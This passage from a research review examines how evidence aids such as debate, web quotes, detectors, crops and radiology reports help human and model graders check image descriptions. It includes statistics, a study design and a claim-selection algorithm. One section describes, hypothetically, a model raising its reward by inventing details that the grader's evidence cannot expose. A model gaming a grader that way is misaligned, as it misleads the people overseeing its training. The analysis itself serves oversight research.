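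In a debate, two models argue for different answers. Results with human judges are mixed, and again come from text:

- In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story with help from people or models who could quote from it. They were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people and 74% after hearing from one person. With AI advisers the figures were 78% and 80%, too close to tell apart.
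- In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a debate between models raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. A single AI adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9% among people with mainstream views.

In the Google DeepMind study, opposing arguments didn't help raters when the model was right and did no significant harm when it was wrong. Raters may have ignored them, since the two arguments together were twice as long as any other aid. Jain and colleagues also note that debate has mainly helped when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, but their raters could search the web themselves.

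Debate could be less useful for ordinary photographs, because the rater can already see whether there is a dog by the door. It may be more useful for X-rays, which the rater can see but can't interpret. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) staged debates about images, but the judge was a model that couldn't see them.

### From sentences to pictures

Over-reliance probably extends to images, since it doesn't seem specific to text. A rater who is unsure whether a distant sign reads 30 or 80 has good reason to accept a confident explanation. But people can check many claims about a photograph at a glance, so they may find it easier to reject a wrong verdict about what it shows than one about the history of a building.

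Quotes were the safest aid, so enlarged crops may be worth trying. A crop shows the rater the evidence without giving a conclusion, though it can still mislead if it shows the wrong sign. A detector's box is closer to a verdict, because a label such as "cup" already identifies the object. If the detector draws no box, the rater may conclude that nothing is there.

People certainly have room to improve. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, gave ten people images with sentences that described them wrongly and asked whether each sentence matched its image. The sentences came from three versions of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, with 100 from each:

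| Version of the model | Accuracy on questions with errors that people often miss | False sentences people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 32.7% | 70.0% |
| Trained for accuracy | 56.8% | 60.0% |
| Trained with larger penalties for errors that are hard to spot | 65.1% | 77.2% |

Training for accuracy improved the model, but people missed more of the errors that remained. Pang and colleagues addressed this by changing the model instead of helping the rater. They measured how many people judged each training example correctly within 20 seconds, then penalized the model more heavily for errors on the examples that fewer people got right. The penalty had a weight of 0.2 when four in five people were right and 0.8 when only one in five was.

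Each detection rate comes from only 100 sentences, and each version made different errors, so some of the differences could be chance. All the sentences were also false, so someone who rejected every one would have scored 100%, and the test doesn't show how often people reject true descriptions.

*MAD-Sherlock* (Lakara, Channing and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing an aid with images. The system checks whether a news photograph has a misleading caption. It searches for web pages that contain the photograph, and two or more models discuss the evidence until they agree or run out of rounds. Participants judged ten photographs with captions, read the system's explanation for each, and could then change their answers. Their average accuracy rose from 60.3% to 76.7%.

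The system itself was right on eight of the ten (80%), so people would have done better by copying it every time. Lakara and colleagues don't report separate results for the two it got wrong, which would show whether people over-relied on it. No group reconsidered its answers without the explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look, although 16 points is a lot for that alone.

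Web searches for photographs can also fail. In *COVE*, Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych (2025) built a system that works out where, when and why a photograph was taken, then uses this context to check the caption. On photographs that professional fact-checkers had investigated, a language model judged 58.2% of captions correctly with the system's context and 95.9% with the true context. People given the system's context would face the same problem.

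Captions that misuse a real photograph are a different problem from descriptions that invent objects. The clearest result on giving human raters extra visual evidence still comes from Vu and colleagues, whose two raters judged computer-vision outputs better when they had the reference image. None of these studies compares human ratings of the same image descriptions with and without detector boxes, enlarged crops, critiques or opposing arguments. Such a study may exist, but until its results are known, the case for giving human raters these aids depends on text experiments and tests with model judges.

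### A test with four groups

To measure what an aid adds, a study needs four sets of grades for the same answers: from non-experts alone, from the aid alone, from non-experts with the aid, and from experts. Suppose the graders check 1,000 statements about images, some true and some false. These numbers are invented:

| Grader | Right, of the 850 the aid gets right | Right, of the 150 the aid gets wrong | Right overall |
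|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 620 | 80 | 70% |
| Aid alone | 850 | 0 | 85% |
| Non-experts with the aid | 765 | 45 | 81% |
| Experts | 815 | 135 | 95% |

The aid raised the non-experts' accuracy by 11 points, but the developer would have done better to use the aid alone, because the non-experts corrected 45 of its mistakes and overruled it on 85 statements where it was right. A study that tested only the non-experts would not have revealed this. They also relied on the aid too much on the last 150 statements, getting 80 right without it and only 45 with it.

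If $a$ is the aid's accuracy, $q_1$ the team's accuracy when the aid is right and $q_0$ its accuracy when the aid is wrong, the team beats the aid only if

$$(1-a)\,q_0 > a\,(1-q_1)$$

The left side is the share of statements on which people correct the aid, and the right side is the share on which they wrongly overrule it. If the aid is right 85% of the time and people catch 30% of its mistakes, they must accept about 95% of its correct verdicts to match the accuracy of the aid alone. The more accurate the aid, the harder this becomes. This difficulty also explains why Jain and colleagues had people rate only the sentences on which the model had low confidence. The model was right on just 60.5% of those, so people could easily improve on it. On the full set, even people with help scored lower than the model.

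Shi and colleagues found that sending questions to people or models this way is hard to do well in other settings. A perfect rule, which picked the right answer whenever either Sonnet or the unaided people gave it, would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of datasets and settings, the best rule they tried for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources.

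The experts' scores show how much non-experts could improve. In the invented example, the aid closes 11 points of the 25-point gap between non-experts and experts. The experts being tested can't also write the answer key, or they would score 100% by definition. In the Google DeepMind study, trained fact-checkers wrote the key and no separate group of experts took the test. Lakara and colleagues did test journalists, who scored 70.0% without help, 10 points below the system. If experts do worse than the aid, their judgment is a poor standard for it, and the answer key must come from another source, such as the original caption.

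A test using image descriptions should include true statements as well as false ones, so that a rater can't do well by rejecting everything. Raters should be assigned to the groups at random. Some should repeat the test after practice, because the quotes that helped Jain and colleagues' raters at first made no clear difference later.

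## How the cases compare, and how far each aid extends what a rater can verify

Without a four-group test on image descriptions, one can compare the aids only through gains that researchers measured in different ways.

| Case | Evidence and who made it | When it is needed | Claims it can settle | Typical error | Best measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRCH | A corrected answer, by the judge itself | Every judgment | Details the judge can already see | The correction repeats a false detail | Judge's accuracy, 66.5% to 75.8% |
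| LLaVA-RLHF | Captions and rationales, by people | Training only | Main objects and scenes | Captions leave out the background | Trained model's MMHal-Bench score, 1.8 to 2.1 out of 6 |
| SENTINEL | Object reports, by two detectors | Training only | Whether an object is there | Both detectors miss a small or hidden object | Trained model's hallucination rate, 52.7% to 4.3% |
| RLAIF-V | Yes-or-no answers, by a labeler model | Training only | Single visible details | The labeler misreads the same thing every time | Pairs people agreed with, 66.7% to 96.7% |
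| UNIHD | Output of a detector, a text reader, a search engine and the judge | Every judgment | Objects, text, outside facts | A tool misreads a sign or finds the wrong place | Judge's Macro-F1, 74.7 to 77.4 |
| ARM-Thinker | Crops and document pages, fetched by the grader | Every judgment | Small details, facts in a document | The grader fetches the wrong region or page | Accuracy with tools off and on, 59.2% to 64.6% |
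| Chest X-ray rewards | Reports, by radiologists | Training only | Findings the radiologist reported or ruled out | Reports leave out harmless findings | Trained model's F1 on five findings, 44.8 to 62.2 |
| Aided human raters | Web quotes, chosen by a model | Every judgment | Facts about the world | Raters copy a wrong verdict if the aid shows one | Raters' accuracy, 67.3% to 73.3% |

"Training only" means the grader needs the aid for every image used in training, but the finished model can describe a new photograph without it.

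Five of these gains are improvements in the grades. For LLaVA-RLHF, SENTINEL and the chest X-ray rewards, the gain is in the model trained on the grades, so it also depends on the training method.

Peng and colleagues compared their own SENTINEL with RLAIF-V on one base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Test | Before training | RLAIF-V | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, response-level hallucination rate | 52.7% | 7.8% | 4.3% |
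| AMBER, response-level hallucination rate | 35.5% | 15.7% | 14.6% |
| HallusionBench, accuracy | 46.9% | 35.4% | 47.6% |
| TextVQA, accuracy | 58.2% | 55.1% | 58.2% |

RLAIF-V's labeler checks many kinds of claims, including those about text and numbers, while SENTINEL's detectors check only objects. Yet the model trained with RLAIF-V got worse at reading text and lost more than 11 points on HallusionBench. A grader that can check more kinds of claims doesn't necessarily produce a model that is more accurate on them. SENTINEL also trains differently, correcting one sentence at a time, which may disturb a model's other abilities less.

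### Attention, access and skill

An aid can point out something the grader could already see. It can give the grader access to something out of view, such as a web page. It can also stand in for a skill the grader lacks, such as reading X-rays.

We can tell these apart by considering how the same grader would answer a narrow question about the disputed claim, given the same input and plenty of time. If it would now get the claim right, it had lacked only attention. If nobody could answer from that input, the grader had lacked access. If someone else could answer but the grader couldn't, it had lacked skill.

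| Case | Main help | Who checked the aid |
|---|---|---|
| BIRCH | Attention | GPT-5 rated the corrected answers |
| RLAIF-V | Attention | People judged a sample of the pairs |
| Aided human raters | Attention | Fact-checkers' labels tested the model's verdicts, though not each quote |
| LLaVA-RLHF | Skill | The researchers treated the captions as ground truth |
| SENTINEL | Skill | Each detector checked the other |
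| Chest X-ray rewards | Skill | Radiologists tested GREEN's error counts on 200 pairs of reports |
| UNIHD | Skill for objects and text, access for outside facts | Three annotators' labels tested the final verdicts |
| ARM-Thinker | Attention, and access for documents | Known answers tested the verdicts, but no reported count shows how often it fetched the right page |

Some of these placements are debatable. In the Google DeepMind study, web quotes mostly saved raters from having to find the right passage, although they seem to provide access to evidence. The raters could already search the web, and search results alone barely helped them.

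Captions describe what anyone can see in the photograph, so they would help a careful person only with attention. Sun and colleagues gave them to LLaVA-RLHF's reward model because it sometimes couldn't detect a hallucination at all. In that case, the captions substituted for visual skill the model lacked.

The radiologist's report is better described as giving GREEN skill than access, because GREEN is a text model and couldn't interpret the X-ray even if it received it. The report does provide some access when the radiologist has compared the X-ray with an earlier one.

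ARM-Thinker is the hardest case to classify. Its tools can give it access to information it couldn't otherwise see, such as a document page it hasn't opened, or small print if software shrank the photograph before the model received it. But ARM-Thinker kept most of its improvement with the tools off, so the improvement probably comes more from better checking habits than from this access.

These differences determine how far each aid helps and who can catch its mistakes. A grader that has merely overlooked a visible detail can check the aid against the image, but it still can't verify details it is unable to see. It may also overcorrect. When Zou and colleagues gave GPT-4o its own direct answer as a reference, its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8% on pairs where the less informative answer was better, but fell from 85.3% to 80.7% on the rest. BIRCH improved both figures, but the judge still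 sometimes chose the richer, false answer even when given an accurate correction.

An aid gives raters access to the evidence only if it finds the right source, and an aid without that access can still seem helpful. On a set of factual questions in the study by Shi and colleagues, groups of raters who received three candidate answers that Sonnet had written without searching the web scored 26.3 points lower than groups without help. The comparison wasn't controlled, but a gap that large suggests the answers misled raters.

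A grader that lacks a skill can't tell when its aid is wrong, so the aid needs a separate check. SENTINEL compares two detectors, which reveals where they disagree but not which objects they both miss. The radiologists' test of GREEN is a better safeguard because radiologists have the skill the grader lacks, but it shows only how well GREEN compares two reports, not whether the original report was right.

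### Errors that no evidence reaches

Suppose a grader's evidence is relevant to 60% of false claims and exposes 90% of those. Out of 100 false claims, the grader catches 54 and misses 46. The evidence is relevant to six of the missed claims but doesn't expose them, and it is irrelevant to the other 40.

Suppose an aid can check 60 of every 100 false claims and catches 90% of those. Catching all 60 would add only six claims, while extending the aid to check 75 false claims at the same 90% rate would add 13 or 14.

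Training makes the gap more important. If training removes the 54 exposed errors and changes nothing else, the model now makes 46 false claims where it used to make 100, and the evidence bears on only six of them. The grader catches about five of the 46, or 12%, even though it works exactly as well as before. In general, if evidence bears on a share $c$ of false claims and exposes a share $d$ of those, the share caught falls from $cd$ to

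$$\frac{cd(1-d)}{1-cd}$$

A grader's accuracy on the untrained model's answers can therefore greatly overstate how many of the trained model's errors it will catch, so developers need to test it again on the trained model's answers.

The 40 errors that the aid cannot check may also increase. If the grader rewards detail, as many model judges do, the model can gain reward without risk by inventing details that the evidence cannot expose. Suppose such errors rise from 40 to 60. The model then makes 66 false claims, 34% fewer than at the start, but a test that covers only the kinds of claims the aid can check would show a 90% drop.

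If the grader doesn't reward detail, training doesn't directly encourage errors in details that go unchecked. It may even reduce them, since SENTINEL's model also improved on counts and attributes, which the detectors never checked.

Results from Yu and colleagues fit the illustration. RLAIF-V lowered LLaVA 1.5 7B's hallucination rate on common objects by 81%, but the share of answers in which people found a hallucination of any kind fell by only 34%. The two tests use mostly different questions, so the gap doesn't prove that the labeler couldn't detect the remaining errors.

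### Choosing what to check

A grader may also lack the resources to run every check that its tools allow. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this problem for a selector that must choose among a model's candidate answers to a question about an image. No check that uses few resources can reliably judge a whole answer, but the selector can spend resources on checking single claims. A grader picking the better answer for a preference pair faces much the same problem.

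The selector starts with information that is easy to compute, such as how many candidates give each answer, and assigns each candidate a score between 0 and 1. It also records which candidates contain a claim, which contradict it and which don't mention it, so one check can help to judge many answers. If a check confirms that a scan is an MRI, scores rise for candidates that call it an MRI, fall for those that call it a CT scan, and stay the same for the rest.

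Best-of-Evidence (BoE) estimates how much each check would raise the score of the leading candidate, and divides by the cost:

$$\text{value}(e) = \frac{1}{c(e)}\left(\sum_{o}\hat p_e(o)\,\max_i s_i(o) \;-\; \max_i s_i\right)$$

Here $c(e)$ is the cost of check $e$, $\hat p_e(o)$ is the estimated probability of result $o$, $s_i$ is the current score of candidate $i$, and $s_i(o)$ is its score after that result. BoE runs the check with the highest value, updates the scores, and repeats until the budget runs out or no remaining check seems worth its cost.

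The size of each update depends on $\kappa$, which measures how well that type of check separates correct candidates from wrong ones. A supporting result adds $\log\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}$ to a candidate's log-odds, and a contradicting result subtracts it. When $\kappa = 0.5$, the check is useless and this amount is zero.

Suppose two candidates have scores of 0.60 and 0.50 and disagree about a claim, and a check with $\kappa = 0.7$ is equally likely to confirm or reject it. If the check supports the leader, the leader's score rises to 0.78. If it supports the other candidate, that candidate takes the lead with 0.70. The average leading score is 0.74, so the check is worth 0.14 before dividing by its cost. If both candidates make the claim, the leading score becomes 0.78 or 0.39, which averages slightly below 0.60. BoE wouldn't run that check, however reliable it was, because the result couldn't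 change the choice.

Zhang and colleagues prove that checking shared claims can take far fewer checks than checking whole answers. With six yes-or-no claims and 64 candidates, one for each combination, six checks identify the right candidate. Checking whole candidates one at a time takes 60 checks to exceed a 95% chance of success. The proof assumes that checks never err and that the candidates cover every combination, which real sets of answers rarely do.

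They also prove a ceiling on how much evidence can improve the choice of a single answer:

$$\text{expected gain} \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(U;T \mid F)}$$

$U$ is how good each candidate really is, $T$ is the checks and their results, and $F$ is the information the selector already had. $I$ is the mutual information between $U$ and $T$ given $F$, which measures how much the checks add to what $F$ shows about the candidates' quality. If they add 0.02 nats (a unit of information), accuracy can't rise by more than 10 percentage points. This limit holds for any single answer scored from 0 to 1, but selecting several answers at once requires a further assumption about how their scores vary. BoE may fall well short of the limit.

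The theory assumes that the selector must use resources to look at the image. Zhang and colleagues note that if the selector started with the complete input, checks that re-examined it would add no information. An ideal reasoner that had the image would therefore gain nothing from BIRCH, and GPT-4o's nine-point gain shows how much of its input it had failed to use. Only access to new information would help an ideal reasoner, but aids to attention and skill are useful because real graders fall short of that ideal.

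### Small gains on medical images

Zhang and colleagues tested BoE on four sets of medical questions. Qwen3-VL-30B wrote 16 answers to each question, and the larger Qwen3-VL-235B checked claims against the images. A simple check against a list of terms cost 1 unit, a check of one claim against the image cost 4, and a check of a whole answer cost 8. The budget was 16 units per question, and the baseline was a majority vote among the 16 answers:

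| Dataset | Questions | Majority vote correct | At least one answer correct | BoE's gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med | 2,334 | 63.3% | 82.1% | 0.26 (−0.47 to 0.99) |
| PathVQA | 9,903 | 29.3% | 61.5% | 0.43 (0.05 to 0.81) |
| PMC-VQA | 10,000 | 36.4% | 65.1% | 0.58 (0.19 to 0.97) |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 33.4% | 64.7% | 0.40 (−0.15 to 0.95) |

BoE gained about half a point at most, and two of its four gains could be zero, whereas a perfect selector would have gained between 19 and 32 points. Across all four sets, BoE corrected 506 of the majority vote's mistakes but replaced 391 of its correct choices with wrong ones. In more than half of the majority vote's failures on MedXpertQA-MM, all 16 answers were wrong, so no selector could have helped.

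The checks were the main weakness. When the larger model checked single claims against the image, $\kappa$ was between 0.50 and 0.54, which is of little use. Checks of whole answers did better, at 0.61 to 0.72. This seems to contradict RLAIF-V, where splitting answers into claims made the grades much more accurate.

Part of the explanation is that $\kappa$ doesn't measure whether the check was right. Correct and incorrect diagnoses may also both include the claim that the scan is an MRI, so confirming it doesn't help to choose between them. RLAIF-V graded long descriptions, in which every false claim counts as an error, whereas the medical tests count only the final answer. The larger model may also have lacked the expertise to check the claims that mattered.

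On three of the sets, a model comparable to the checker also judged whether the final answers were correct, which may have inflated the results for whole-answer checks. But MedXpertQA-MM is multiple-choice, so its answers can be graded without such a model, and whole-answer checks still did better there (0.64, versus 0.51 to 0.53 for single claims).

The selection rule itself has little support so far. BoE clearly beat random checks only on VQA-Med, where it could use whole-answer checks and the random policy couldn't. On MedXpertQA-MM, where both could use the same types of checks, BoE got three more questions right out of 2,000. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\kappa$ from the questions they tested on, so results on new questions could be worse.

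### Grounds for optimism

Checking a claim is usually easier than writing a whole answer, which is one reason to expect more from these aids and is how RLAIF-V's self-graded model could improve. But an easier question doesn't help a grader read a blurred sign. The medical tests add a second limit, because a claim can be easy to check but irrelevant to which answer is better.

Another reason is that different graders make different mistakes. On text tasks, Shi and colleagues measured the correlation between graders' errors, where 0 means that errors coincide only by chance and 1 means that they always coincide. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini but only 0.41 between a model and a group of unaided people. Suppose two graders each miss 20% of false claims. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.41 the figure is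 10.6%, and with 0.60 it is 13.6%. A second grader therefore still helps, and a person helps more than another model does.

That advantage shrinks if the person sees the model's output first, so developers should collect the human grade before showing the aid. They still need a reliable rule for deciding which to trust when the person and the model disagree, and Shi and colleagues didn't find one.

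### Grounds for doubt

Many aids share training data, and often components, with the models they check, so they can have the same blind spots. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) lists reliance on external models as an open problem for systems that check several kinds of hallucination.

The best way to avoid mistakes shared by the aid and the model is to use evidence with a different origin, such as the source text behind olmOCR 2's pages, which can't repeat a text-recognition model's mistakes. If no such source exists, a developer can at least use hand-labelled images to measure how often the aid and the model make the same mistake.

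Other claims can't be checked with any available evidence. A photograph of a park bench may not show the park's name, and a search may not find it. If a grader rejected every claim it couldn't confirm, and 80% of those claims were true, it would punish four true claims for each false one, and the model would learn to say less.

A better response is to reward the model for admitting uncertainty. Sun and colleagues argue that example answers teach a model to guess, because the people who write them don't know what the model can perceive. Grades could correct this because they apply to what the model itself wrote. The grader would need to recognize when a question can't be answered from the image. Zou and colleagues' judge could do this when they asked it about the park directly.

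The most serious doubt is that these aids will become less useful as models improve. In the earlier example of a single detector with 90% recall, 80% of the objects the model mentioned were real, and an object that the detector didn't find was absent about 70% of the time. If the model improves until 98% of the objects it mentions are real, that 70% falls to 16% with the same detector, so about five out of six of the mentioned objects it misses are actually in the image.

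An aid can still be useful to a stronger model if the grader consults it selectively. Suppose the grader uses the detector only for objects whose presence it is unsure about, and half of those are real. If the detector works as well on these objects as on the rest, an object it doesn't find is absent about 90% of the time. That condition is hard to meet because these objects are often small, dark or half hidden, which makes them harder for the detector to find too.
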